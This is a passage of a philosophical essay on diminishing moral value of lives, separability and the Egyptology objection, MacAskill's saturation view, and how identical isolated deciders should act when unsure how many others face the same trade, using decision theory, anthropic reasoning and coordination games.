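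Wilkinson's second argument does apply to the exponential function. It concerns people who are uncertain about the past. Suppose someone can save one life for certain or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10,000. With the bounded function, the sure life scores 10 and the gamble about 0.1. Now add the total value of the past, which could be positive or negative. Suppose its average distance from zero is 1,000 lives' worth of value, and its probability falls exponentially with distance from zero in both directions.

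Under these assumptions, the gamble is more likely than the sure life to reach any given level of total value. The sure life makes the difference only if the past falls short of that level by less than one life's worth. The gamble, when it succeeds, makes the difference if the past falls short by anything up to 10,000 lives' worth. For every level, a shortfall in the second range is more than 1,000 times as likely as one in the first, which more than makes up for the gamble's 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The gamble therefore stochastically dominates the sure life, and anyone who prefers more value to less should choose it, even if they would take the sure life when they knew exactly what had happened in the past.

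Wilkinson develops the point with a case about the Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists know less well than Egypt. In this case, a decider accepts Background Independence and would refuse the gamble if the past were known. They can predict that they would want the sure life after the excavations, whatever was found. Before the excavations, however, they have to prefer the gamble. Wilkinson thinks it would be better to accept gambles on tiny chances of enormous value than to reason like this.

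### What the objection assumes

Wilkinson's arguments assume totalism, the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so they already treat value as linear in the number of equally good lives. He says that a hundredth dollar or apple can be worth less than the first, but that it is incoherent to say this of units of moral value. This is true by definition. But someone with a square-root value function can accept it, because they claim that the hundredth life adds fewer units of value than the first. Since they reject totalism, the argument against them has to rely on the intuition that Egypt is irrelevant.

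The argument from uncertainty also assumes that there is no limit to how bad the past might have been. If there were a worst possible past, the sure life would guarantee a total at least one life better than that. The gamble would not guarantee this, so it could not dominate. The exponential decider faces a problem in the example only because extremely bad pasts are possible, and these make the expected disutility infinite whichever option they choose. They could reply that there is a limit to how much the people of the Indus Valley could have suffered. Wilkinson argues elsewhere that we may have to allow for infinitely many possible values of distant events, but this does not rule out a worst case, because infinitely many values can lie between two limits.

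A defender of non-linear value might try to avoid the Egypt objection by applying the value function to one region at a time. But location would then matter, and applying the function separately to each region would have the same problem as applying it separately to each instance. A function of the whole universe's total avoids this problem. Under it, a life next door affects the value of saving someone exactly as much as a life in another galaxy does. It requires that the number of lives matter, wherever and whenever they exist.

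### How much separability is possible

*Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2023) sets out a proof by Russell that adding the same thing to two gambles must sometimes change their ranking. One might expect the ranking never to change if distant events are irrelevant. The proof uses the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 units of value with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on for ever.

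1. Someone tosses a fair coin. Under option H, they play the game if the coin lands heads and get nothing if it lands tails. Under option T, they play on tails and get nothing on heads. The two options give the same chances of the same results, so they are equally good.
2. Now add the same background to both: a distant event that pays exactly what H pays, settled by the same coin and the same game.
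3. H with this background pays twice the game's prize on heads and nothing on tails. Its possible results are 0 with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on.
4. T with this background pays the game's prize however the coin lands. Its results are 2 with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on.
5. T is now better, since it replaces a half chance of 0 with a half chance of 2 and is otherwise just as good. The background has changed the ranking.

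Wilkinson therefore restricts the principle to backgrounds that are probabilistically independent of the options, as events in ancient Egypt normally are. This avoids the contradiction, but the restricted principle is still strong. Combined with stochastic dominance, it implies almost everything that maximising expected value does, because some uncertain background will make the option with the higher expected value dominate the other.

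| Backgrounds that must not change a ranking | Preferences that remain |
|---|---|
| Any certain background, when the options are also certain | Any attitude to risk, but the value of outcomes must be a sum over lives |
| A fixed amount added to two gambles | Linear or exponential utility, for those who maximise expected utility |
| An independent uncertain amount, with no worst case | Almost exactly the maximisation of expected value |
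| Any uncertain amount, including one linked to the gambles | None that respect stochastic dominance, if prizes can grow without limit |

The first row needs a few further assumptions, such as that it does not matter who has which level of wellbeing. Even so, anyone who accepts this row has rejected the idea that lives have diminishing value in sure trades. Someone with a square-root function will therefore object to this row, before any gambles are introduced.

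Wilkinson admits that the restriction to independent backgrounds needs justifying, because the intuition about Egypt seems to support the stronger principle equally well. One possible justification is that linked backgrounds change how risky the options are, while independent ones do not. He rejects this because the restricted principle itself rules out almost all concern about risk. He also considers the sure-thing principle, under which an option is better overall if it would be better whatever the answer to some question turned out to be. But the general form of that principle leads to another contradiction once St Petersburg games are allowed, so he turns to a narrower form, which covers only cases where the same two options recur with different fixed amounts added. Deriving separability from this form requires the premise that a fixed background makes no difference, which someone with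 a square-root value function does not accept.

### A hundred copies, and fifty more

The best reason to let the background affect a choice is that some things people value seem to depend on it. For example, Wei Dai prefers keeping one of the hundred identical simulations for certain to a 1% chance of keeping them all. He calls the intuition behind this preference "identical copy immortality", meaning that losing the other copies does little harm as long as one lives on.

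One reader of *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* imagined that fifty more copies were safe elsewhere. The table shows how this changes the value each option adds, compared with losing all hundred copies, under three value functions.

| Value function | Safe copies elsewhere | Keep one for certain | 1% chance of keeping all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | 50 | 1 | 1 |
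| Square root | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Square root | 50 | 0.070 | 0.052 |
| 1 if any copy survives, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 if any copy survives, otherwise 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If value is linear, the fifty copies make no difference to the choice. If value follows the square root, the sure copy is ten times as good as the gamble without the fifty copies, but only about a third better with them. If all that matters is that at least one copy survives, it no longer matters which option is chosen once the fifty copies exist.

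Someone who wants their world to survive in some form has to care whether it survives elsewhere, so it is hard to see this concern as a mistake about irrelevant facts. Insisting that the fifty copies cannot matter implies that nobody could reasonably have such a wish.

The reader used the variant to argue in the other direction. If the universe is large enough, some copies of our world will surely continue whatever happens to these hundred, so perhaps we should already be indifferent between the two options. The reader then added a third option, in which the organisation turns off every server and spends the money on a good time. Anyone who cares only that at least one copy survives should be willing to choose it, given that others are safe. The reader would refuse it and expected others to do the same, so extra copies must be worth something to these people even when others are safe. This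 counts against the last value function in the table, but a square-root function is consistent with refusing the third option, provided the good time is not worth too much.

Dai recognized that if copies in other places make death matter less, then copies in other branches of quantum mechanics or in other possible worlds should too, and we should hardly mind dying. He said that his intuition does not extend that far and that he had no theory to explain why. So anyone who lets the background affect a choice must also decide what the background includes.

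Nick Bostrom, in *Quantity of Experience*, gives reasons to doubt the intuition. He asks whether two brains in the same state have two experiences or share one, and argues for two. If they shared one, it would be harmless to copy a brain in severe pain, and torturing someone would not matter if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere, in which case nobody could cause any pain. On this view, your brain might also start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it reaches a state that exists nowhere else, and stop at 10:34.

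Bostrom's conclusion is about how many experiences there are, so Dai could accept it and still hold that the second of two identical experiences adds less value than the first. But the torture example is also uncomfortable for this position, because few people would think that a victim's pain matters even slightly less when a distant copy is suffering in the same way. The intuition that extra copies count for less seems to depend on imagining good lives.

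### Value that depends on variety

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) presents a draft of a theory, developed by the philosopher William MacAskill with Christian Tarsney, in which similar lives add less and less value. MacAskill compares two worlds of equal size. In one, a vast number of people lead excellent lives of very different kinds. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. The second world has higher total and average wellbeing and is more equal, but he thinks the first is better. He also argues that most people, if offered an extremely long life, would choose a wide range of wonderful experiences over the single best one repeated for ever, even if they could be sure of never getting bored.

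MacAskill's theory arranges all possible kinds of experience in a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds what he calls intensity to its point and nearby points, in proportion to how good it is. A concave function with an upper limit converts the intensity at each point into value, and the value of the world is the sum of these values across the landscape. By default, he treats bad experiences the same way and subtracts the result.

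In a simplified version, the landscape has nine cells and intensity x in a cell is worth x/(x + 1). The value of a world containing only copies of one life stays below 6, however many copies there are, because they can reach at most six cells, while the value of a varied world can approach 9.

With the same function, the background can reverse a choice. Suppose someone can add either 1 unit of intensity to a red cell or half a unit to a green one, and we ignore the spread between cells. If both cells are empty, the red option adds 0.5 and the green option adds 0.33. If the red cell already contains 3 units, which could be anywhere in the universe, the red option adds only 0.05, so the green option is much better.

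MacAskill accepts that his theory violates separability and calls this "a feature of the view, not a bug". Variety is a relation between lives, so a theory that values it must take account of what else exists. He cites a theorem by Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson showing that, given some standard assumptions, only critical-level views satisfy separability. These views add up the amount by which each life exceeds some fixed level of wellbeing, and totalism is the case where that level is zero. Anyone who rejects these views therefore has to reject separability as well.

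He also argues that his violation is milder than most. If two populations affect different parts of the landscape, the value of both together is the sum of their separate values. Aliens whose experiences are nothing like ours are therefore irrelevant to our choices, and so are ancient Egyptians if the lives we might create differ from theirs. But if trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed and we were choosing whether to create another, he thinks it would be natural to take them into account and make something new instead. He suggests that value may be almost linear until there are very many similar lives.

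On MacAskill's theory, the repeated-decision argument depends on what the instances save as well as how many of them trade. In the original case, only the number mattered. If a hundred like-minded deciders on distant planets save people with very different experiences, the values add up and no conflict arises. If each saves the same person in an identical copy of the same world, later copies add less value and the conflict returns. The deciders can be exact copies of one another in the first case too. Being similar makes them choose alike, but value diminishes only when what they save is similar.

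The theory's treatment of suffering is much harder to accept, and MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against it. If a world already contains enough suffering of one kind, more of the same makes it only slightly worse. Adding a vast amount of that suffering together with one life barely worth living could then be better than adding nothing. This is the counterpart of Bostrom's torture case, and people who find the Egyptology objection unconvincing for good lives may find it convincing here.

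MacAskill replies that any theory with a limit on how bad things can be faces a similar problem under uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain enormous suffering. They can do nothing or act, and acting adds one barely good life if the universe is otherwise empty but a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the existing suffering is close enough to the limit, maximising expected value favours acting. He also considers letting bad experiences add up without limit while capping the value of good ones, but tiny chances of enormous suffering would then dominate every decision.

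So even if the background matters for good lives, it may not matter for bad ones. Accepting that it matters also means that an isolated instance can't tell whether its trade is worth making, because that depends on how many others have saved something similar.

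## What should an instance do if it does not know how many others there are?

An instance that has no information about other instances is not entitled to ignore them, because not knowing whether others exist is different from believing that none do. Premise 2 of the original argument tells each instance to decide as it would if it were the only one, so an instance that obeys it acts as if it had ruled the others out.

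The main reply open to a defender of non-linear value is that an isolated instance should weigh the possibilities, as people usually do when they lack a fact that matters to their choice. It needs a *prior* over how many instances face the same offer, meaning the probabilities it gives to each number before it gets further evidence. It also needs some view of what the others will do. Since they share its preferences and evidence, a natural approach is to ask which policy would be best if all of them followed it.

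We can imagine a planner who shares the instances' value function and writes one rule for all of them, but cannot tell them apart or speak to them afterwards. Legislators are in roughly this position, since they write rules for people whose circumstances they don't yet know.

### A known number of instances

Each trade in the earlier example saves one life at a loss of 3, so k trades are worth 10√k − 3k in total. Three trades give the highest total, 8.32. If the instances had serial numbers, the planner could tell numbers 1, 2 and 3 to trade and the rest to refuse. If nothing distinguishes the instances, the planner can still tell each one to trade with some probability p.

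If there are a hundred instances and K of the other ninety-nine trade, one more trade adds 10(√(K + 1) − √K) in lives and gives up 3. The planner should raise p until the expected gain in lives from one more trade falls to 3. This happens at a p of about 3.3%, where the policy is worth 7.37. At 3% it is worth 7.34, so a small error in p matters little. Under the best policy, there is a 61% chance of two, three or four trades and a 3.5% chance of none.

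| Number of instances | Best probability of trading | Worth of that policy | Worth if all trade | Worth with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 3 | 100% | 8.32 | 8.32 | 8.32 |
| 10 | 33% | 7.66 | 1.62 | 8.32 |
| 100 | 3.3% | 7.37 | −200 | 8.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 in a million | 7.34 | −2,990,000 | 8.32 |

Being unable to communicate reduces the best possible total by less than 1, however many instances there are. The original argument compared −200 with zero because it gave the instances only two options, that all trade or all refuse. If each instance instead decides at random whether to trade, with the same probability as the others, they can achieve nearly 90% of the best possible total.

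*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies problems of this kind, in which identical agents share a payoff. In its simplest example, one group of passengers needs a taxi home and another needs a taxi to work. Two identical self-driving taxis score 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they both go to the same place. If they must follow the same rule, each should toss a fair coin, which scores 1.5 on average.

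They prove that no single agent can improve the result by departing from the best common policy while the others keep to it. With the hundred instances, when the others trade with probability 3.3%, a further trade gains 3 on average and costs 3, so an instance acting alone cannot improve the result by either trading or refusing. Agents could often do better if they could depart from the policy together, in different ways. For example, the taxis would score 2 if one agreed to go home and the other to work.

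Randomizing does not always help. In another of their examples, ten robots score 1 if they all choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. If each robot chose between b and c at random, they would have at most a 39% chance of the higher score, so their best common policy is to choose a.

### An unknown number

In *Acausal trade*, a series of posts about deals between agents who cannot interact but can reason about each other, Armstrong remarks that uncertainty about the number of agents affects utilities with diminishing returns differently from utilities that count a simple total. With linear value, a 1% chance that a hundred agents each save a life is as good as one agent certainly saving one. With the square-root function, it is only a tenth as good, as with Dai's hundred copies.

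The price in the running example does not diminish in this way. The expected total price is the same for one certain trade as for a 1% chance of a hundred trades. A prior that includes large numbers of instances therefore makes the trade less attractive, even if the average number of trades stays the same.

Let q be the chance that there are a hundred instances, and suppose that otherwise there is only one. If V(p) is the worth of a policy for a hundred instances, the same policy is now worth

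(1 − q) × 7p + q × V(p).

If q, the probability that there are a hundred instances rather than one, is 1%, always trading is worth 0.99 × 7 − 0.01 × 200 = 4.93, and no other policy does better. If q is 50%, always trading is worth −96.5, and the best policy is to trade with a probability of 3.4%, which is worth 3.80. Almost all of that value comes from the case with a hundred instances, since a lone instance that trades so rarely gains almost nothing.

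| Chance of 100 instances | Worth of always trading | Best policy | Its worth | Worth if all learn the number first | Gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | always trade | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0 |
| 1% | 4.93 | always trade | 4.93 | 7.00 | 2.1 |
| 5% | −3.35 | trade with probability 9.2% | 0.73 | 7.02 | 6.3 |
| 50% | −96.5 | trade with probability 3.4% | 3.80 | 7.19 | 3.4 |
| 100% | −200 | trade with probability 3.3% | 7.37 | 7.37 | 0 |

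Always trading is the best policy if the chance that there are a hundred instances is at most about 2.7%. Above that, the planner has to compromise, and at around 5% the compromise is poor. The probability of trading that suits a lone instance would be disastrous if there were a hundred, and lowering it enough to suit a hundred wastes the lone instance's opportunity.

The ranking of gambles can reverse in the same way. The last section considered a choice between saving one life for sure and an even chance of saving three or none. A lone square-root decider prefers the sure life, valuing it at 10 and the gamble at 8.66. For a hundred deciders, the gambles are worth about 122.3 and the sure lives 100. Gambling gains much more in the second case than it loses in the first, so always gambling beats always taking the sure life once the chance that there are a hundred instances rather than one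 passes about 5.7%.

### What the number is worth

The last two columns of the table show what the planner would gain if every instance could learn how many there are before choosing. A lone instance would trade, which yields 7, and each of a hundred would trade with probability 3.3%, which yields 7.37. The gain is the average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each case, minus the value of the best policy for instances that don't know the number. With a 1% chance of a hundred instances, the gain is about 2.1. It peaks at about 6.3 when the chance is near 5%, then falls as the chance rises further.

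At 5%, perfect coordination would be worth 7.07, and just knowing how many instances there are would be worth 7.02. So nearly all the loss comes from not knowing the number, rather than from being unable to divide the work. Instances with linear value would gain nothing from knowing the number, because they would make the same trade whatever it was.

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, described two puzzles that show how the number of participants matters. In the first, the Platonia Dilemma, a trillionaire writes to twenty people who cannot contact each other. Anyone may claim a billion dollars by telegram, but if two or more people reply, nobody gets anything. Hofstadter calculated that each person should roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one chosen face comes up, which gives a 38% chance of exactly one reply.

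In the second, readers of *Scientific American* could enter a real lottery whose prize was a million dollars divided by the number of entries. No reader knew how many others were taking part. The magazine had a circulation of about a million, and Hofstadter estimated that perhaps 100,000 people had more than glanced at the column and one in ten of those had read it carefully. For 10,000 readers, he calculated that each should roll a die with about 6,667 sides and enter only if one particular side came up. The average prize would be nearly $520,000, with a 22% chance that nobody entered.

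A bad estimate would have greatly reduced the average prize. If 1,000 readers, rather than 10,000, had used the same die, the average would have been about $134,000, because usually nobody would have entered. With 100,000 readers, it would have been about $72,000. Hofstadter actually received more than 2,000 replies. Readers could claim as many entries as they liked, and some claimed numbers like a googolplex, which reduced the prize to practically nothing.

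The two possible errors are less evenly matched in the life-saving case, where underestimating the number of instances is worse than overestimating it. The policy that suits a hundred instances is worth 2.0 if there are really ten, compared with the 7.66 they could have had. If there are really a thousand, about 33 of them trade and the total is −42. A planner who is unsure of the number should therefore err towards assuming too many, because what the instances give up grows in proportion to the number of trades, while the value of the lives saved does not.

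### The number as an instance sees it

The planner's probabilities may not be the right ones for an instance working out its own situation. In *Random-Player Games*, Milchtaich (2004) considers a game that is equally likely to have one player or a million identical players. Milchtaich argues that each player should put the odds that there are others at a million to one in favor, rather than even, because the even chance of being alone describes the game as seen from outside. A player who imagines the possible states of the world has to include some in which that player doesn't exist.

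In his general formula, the chance that a player is one of n players is n times the prior probability of n players, divided by the expected number of players. If there is a 1% chance of a hundred instances and otherwise only one, the formula implies that an instance should think it about equally likely that it is one of the hundred or the only one. If the planner considers the two cases equally likely, the instance should be 99% sure that there are others.

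An instance that put its own even odds into the planner's formula would value always trading at −97 instead of 4.93, so it would refuse to trade. It would count the large group twice, once because most instances belong to it and again because the group's total result is large. The figures in the tables depend on the planner's probabilities, and an instance that starts from its own must reason further to reach the same policy.

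A participant's probabilities for the number of *other* players match an outsider's probabilities for the *total* only when the total follows a Poisson distribution, which describes the count of many independent events that are each unlikely. *A survey of queueing systems with strategic timing of arrivals* (2020) states this result for people deciding when to join a queue. Under this distribution, if an outsider expects three instances on average, each instance expects three besides itself. Myerson, in *Population Uncertainty and Poisson Games*, built a general theory of games on this assumption and applied it to elections in which voting is costly. The assumption makes the calculations easier, but it gives an isolated instance no reason to think that the number of its counterparts follows that distribution.

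### Experiments with group size

Hillenbrand and Winter (2017), in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty*, tested how people respond to uncertainty about group size. They used the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone in a group benefits if at least one member makes a personal sacrifice, such as bringing a corkscrew to a barbecue. This is an extreme case of diminishing value, because a second corkscrew adds nothing.

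Each participant received €10 if anyone in the group volunteered, and volunteering cost €4 or €5. Some participants knew that they were in a group of three. Others knew only that the group was equally likely to have two, three or four members, or equally likely to have one, three or five. Participants set their probability of volunteering by choosing how many of the 100 balls in a virtual urn would be blue, and they volunteered if the computer drew a blue ball.

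If each player cares only about their own payoff and volunteering costs €4, the equilibrium probability of volunteering is about 36% in a group of three, 39% when the group size may be two, three or four, and 58% when it may be one, three or five. Much of the last increase comes from the possibility of being alone, because a lone player gets nothing without volunteering. The participants did volunteer more when the size was uncertain. As the reply recommends, they acted more often when they might be the only one who could.

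The experimenters also had to make the announced chances correct for each participant, so they drew one group size for the whole session and sorted everybody into groups of that size. If they had instead formed equal numbers of groups of one, three and five, a participant's chances of being in a group of each size would have been 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, as Milchtaich's formula implies.

However, in a later field experiment with more than 2,000 people in an online labour market, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025, *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*) found that team size had no effect on volunteering, contrary to their theoretical predictions. The workers tended to volunteer when they believed that others would, even where this was very inefficient. People may therefore adjust poorly to the number of others even when they know it, though the planner's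 calculation is about what they should do.

### Two questions with two answers

Someone going to a barbecue alone should take a corkscrew. If they then learn that twenty other people with the same habits are coming, they might reasonably roll a die to decide whether to take one. Their attitude to corkscrews has not changed, and their first decision was not a mistake.

The square-root decider is in the same position. It can say that one life is worth more than 3 if nobody else is saved, but that a hundred lives are not worth more than 300, because these are answers to different questions. An instance that is sure it is alone faces the first question. An instance that knows it is one of a hundred faces a third question, which is what to do as a member of that group, and it answers by trading with a probability of 3.3%.

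If the instance first thinks it is almost certainly alone and later discovers ninety-nine others, it may plan to trade and then change its mind. It still ranks every possible total as it did before, from the 8.32 for three trades down to the −200 for a hundred. Only its belief about which total its policy will produce has changed. It would be inconsistent if it ranked the same two totals differently on the two occasions.

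If there are a hundred instances but they never find this out, and each thinks it has only a 1% chance of being true, each follows the best policy and trades, for a total of −200. The charge of inconsistency assumed that a sound preference cannot lead to such a loss, but under uncertainty this can happen to anyone. A hundred instances with linear value might each accept a very favourable bet and all lose because a single coin toss settled every bet. The assumption is reasonable if it concerns a policy's prospects given what the instances believe, and always trading satisfies it here, since 4.93 is greater than zero.

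The reply does have a limit, because if each of the hundred instances has strong but misleading evidence that it is alone, even the best reasoning will lead them all to trade. Their error is then a false belief about the world, and we can learn little from the result about how they value lives.

### Where the prior comes from

One objection is that an isolated instance has no good way to choose its prior. Hillenbrand and Winter told participants the prior, and Hofstadter could start from his magazine's circulation. Someone wondering about like-minded deciders on distant planets has no comparable information. They also can't treat every number as equally likely, because equal probabilities over all the whole numbers cannot add up to one.

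The choice of prior matters a great deal, as two simple examples show. The first prior gives a 50% chance of one instance, a 25% chance of two, and so on, halving each time. The reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* who defended unbounded value used the same pattern for the number of planets in the universe. With this prior, always trading is the best policy and is worth about 7.5.

The second prior makes the probability of n instances proportional to 1/n². It gives a 61% chance of being alone and a 94% chance of no more than ten instances. But the average number of instances is infinite, because the probabilities of large numbers shrink too slowly. Any nonzero probability of trading therefore gives an infinite expected loss. Unlike under the first prior, the only acceptable policy is never to trade, even though the second prior gives the instance a higher chance of being alone.

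Capping the second prior at some largest number of instances makes the result finite, but the result then depends on the cap. Always trading is worth about 5.2 if the cap is 100 and about −23 if it is a billion. So an instance would have to settle on the largest possible number of its counterparts before it could decide whether to save someone in front of it.

Milchtaich found a more technical difficulty. Suppose there are infinitely many potential players, each with a name, and no limit to how many might be selected at random. No selection probabilities can give all the players the same beliefs about how many others there are, although identical players presumably should have them. He avoids this by drawing the players from a continuous range of types. He also extends his framework to players with any subjective beliefs about the numbers, but the framework does not determine which of those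 beliefs are reasonable.

A defender of non-linear value can answer that premise 2 doesn't avoid the need for a prior. Deciding as if one were alone gives the same results as a prior that assigns probability 1 to there being only one instance, which is harder to justify than almost any other prior. The critic might reply that premise 2 involves no belief about the other instances and only makes them irrelevant. But treating them as irrelevant is separability, which the square-root decider has already rejected.

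So the rejoinder shows that a non-linear value function may give an isolated instance very little guidance, but it does not restore the charge of inconsistency. The prior is only part of the difficulty, because an instance needs to know the value function's shape as well as its own place on the curve. One commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* asked how anyone with a bounded value function would work out where the limit lies.

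### Telescopes

Another objection, from Beckstead and Thomas, is that decisions at home should not depend on remote places. *Introduction to expected value fanaticism* puts it this way: "we don't need a telescope to decide what we morally ought to do." But according to the planner's calculation, a telescope that counted the instances could be worth up to 6.3, almost as much as a lone instance gains by trading.

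Very small probabilities make the objection stronger. Suppose an instance is almost certain that it is alone, but allows a one-in-a-million chance that there are a billion others like it. Always trading then has an expected value of about −2,993, so the instance should refuse a trade that would almost certainly do good. A tiny probability of an enormous number controls its choice, even though it has the kind of bounded or concave value function that people often adopt to prevent this.

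A reader of *Introduction to expected value fanaticism* suspected that people greatly overestimate small probabilities, especially where they know least. That may be right, but in this case always trading would be better than refusing only if the probability were below about 2 in a billion.

The problem arises because the price has linear value and can therefore grow without limit. If the total price could never count for more than 200, a one-in-a-million chance of any number of instances would lower the value of always trading by at most about 0.0002. If the value of the price diminished in the same way as that of the lives, the conflict would disappear, and the instance could trade without any prior over the number of instances. The rejoinder therefore succeeds against someone who gives lives diminishing value but counts the price in full. Against someone who limits the value of both, it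 shows only that moderate probabilities still matter, such as a 5% chance of a hundred instances.

Another commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* suggested that dependence on remote facts may trouble people less in practice, when they add value a little at a time and can see each addition doing less good than the last. Someone distributing food in one town might notice this, but an isolated instance can't, because the lives that reduce the value of its contribution are all elsewhere.

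### Whether linear value avoids the problem

Linear value appears to avoid all of these difficulties. If every life is worth 10, the trade is worth making however many instances there are, so the instance doesn't need a prior over their number or a way to observe them. This is a practical advantage, but the convenience of a value function is weak evidence that it is correct.

The advantage also depends on the trades having separate effects. Hofstadter's calculations treat money as linear, but his readers still needed to know how many of them there were, because each entry reduced the prize for everyone. The two taxis also need to take each other into account, because they waste a journey if they both serve the same group. If two instances might send medicine to the same patient, they would need to think about each other even if every life had the same value. Linear value removes one reason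 to care about the number of other instances, but not any reason that comes from how their actions combine.

Linear value also needs probabilities that give a defined expected value. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence supports a probability distribution over the total value of humanity's future whose expected value is undefined. One example is the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but gives extreme results so much probability that no average exists. A decider with linear value can still accept the life-saving trade, since the trade gains 7 for each instance whatever the rest of the future holds. But if the options themselves affect the future in such unpredictable ways, the decider cannot compare their expected values without an extension to the theory. Wilkinson proposes one, and also finds a surprising argument for risk aversion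 in these cases.

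## Can each instance reason its way to the best policy?

The planner in the last section chose one rule for everybody, using an outsider's probabilities. An instance has to choose when it already knows that at least one instance exists. If it reasoned its way to a different policy from the planner's, the defence of non-linear value would be much weaker, because isolated deciders have no planner to instruct them. Whether this happens depends on which trades the instance treats as results of its decision and how it weighs worlds with different numbers of observers.

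### Counting trades and weighing worlds

Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes. An instance that follows it counts only its *own effect*, the difference that one more trade makes given what the others do. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what the agent should expect to happen if it performs the act. Since the other instances reason the same way, an instance that decides to trade should expect them all to trade, so it counts the *joint effect* of all their trades.

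The Sleeping Beauty problem is the standard example for weighing worlds. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets out the two usual answers:

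- The *self-sampling assumption* keeps an outsider's probability for each world and treats the observer as a random member of whichever world is real. Beauty's probability for heads stays at 1/2, so people who accept this answer are called halfers.
- The *self-indication assumption* treats the observer as a random pick from all the observers who might exist. Heads accounts for one of three equally likely awakenings, so thirders give it a probability of 1/3.

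In the life-saving trade, an instance that uses self-sampling assigns the same probability as the planner to there being a hundred instances. Self-indication multiplies the weight of the large group by a hundred, as Milchtaich's formula did. If the planner's probability is 5%, an instance that uses self-indication puts it at 84%.

### The four combinations

In the earlier example, there is either one instance or a hundred, and k trades are worth 10√k − 3k. A single trade gains 7, a hundred trades together lose 200, and the hundredth trade adds about 2.5 to the loss. The table shows the value an instance assigns to trading when it expects all its counterparts to trade.

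| Method | 1% chance of 100 instances | 5% chance of 100 instances |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's value for always trading | +4.93 | −3.35 |
| Self-sampling, own effect | +6.9 | +6.5 |
| Self-sampling, joint effect | +4.93 | −3.35 |
| Self-indication, own effect | +2.2 | −1.0 |
| Self-indication, joint effect | −97 | −167 |

When the chance of a hundred instances is 5%, an instance that combines self-sampling with counting only its own effect still trades, even though always trading has negative expected value in advance. It gives the large group a weight of only 5% and then counts only one of that group's hundred trades. It would keep trading until that chance reached about 74%.

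If the chance of a hundred instances is 1%, an instance that combines self-indication with the joint effect refuses a trade the planner would recommend. This is the double counting described in the last section. The instance would refuse even if the chance were only 1 in 2,000.

The other two combinations agree with the planner at both probabilities. With self-sampling and the joint effect, the instance's sum is the same as the planner's. Self-indication with the own effect agrees because it also accounts for group size. If the planner makes everyone slightly more likely to trade, a hundred instances change their behaviour in the large group and only one does in the small group, so the planner multiplies the effect of one further trade by a hundred in the large group. Self-indication includes the same factor in the probabilities.

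*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows the double counting in a version of Sleeping Beauty with plain money payoffs. Beauty gets 5 for choosing Left if the coin landed heads, or 2 for each time she chooses Right if it landed tails. Before the coin toss, the expected value of choosing Left is 2.5 and that of choosing Right is 2. A thirder who counts the joint effect of her choices across both tails awakenings values Left at 1/3 × 5, or about 1.7, and Right at 2/3 × 4, or about 2.7, so she wrongly chooses Right.

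Halfers who count only their own effect can lose money too. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a bet that pays $1.10 if the decision maker is in the world with one awakening and loses $1 otherwise. The bet looks favourable at even odds, but in the world with two awakenings the decision maker accepts it twice and loses $2, so the average result is a loss of 45 cents.

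Both examples have linear payoffs. With linear value, an instance offered the life-saving trade accepts it under all four methods, because each trade is worth 7 in either world. But when the payoff depends on which world is real, a linear decider can go wrong in the same two ways. So a bad result from one of these combinations is not evidence against the square root.

### Why no instance gains by leaving the best policy

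McLennan's *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (1998) studies voters who want the same result but have different information. Its argument rests on the property that the last section used for the taxis and the life-saving trade. When all players share the same payoff, the best common policy is an equilibrium, meaning no player gains by being the only one to depart from it.

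Suppose a hundred instances each trade with probability 2%, below the best rate of 3.3%. If one instance traded for certain rather than refusing, the expected total would rise by about 1.15. If all hundred instead raised their probability by a tenth of a percentage point, the total would rise by about 0.11, which is nearly 100 × 0.001 × 1.15. The gains almost add up because two instances would hardly ever change their acts at once. So whenever one instance can improve the total by departing from a policy, a small shift by everyone also improves it, and the policy wasn't the best one.

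Emmons and colleagues extend the result to policies that are only locally best, meaning that no small change by everyone improves them. This also shows that counting only one's own effect can support a policy that is far from the best. Suppose n lives are worth n², as in the first section, and each of ten instances can make a trade that saves one life but gives up 3 units of value. If nobody else trades, one trade loses 2, so an instance should refuse. If the other nine trade, one more trade gains 16, so it should trade. Universal refusal and universal trading are therefore both equilibria, although refusal is worth 0 and trading is worth 70.

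Trading with a probability of 1/9 also passes the test, because one more trade then gains exactly nothing on average. Yet it is the worst of all the common policies, at −1.1. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves that the equilibria of causal decision theory with a general form of thirding are exactly the points that meet the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, which a minimum can also meet.

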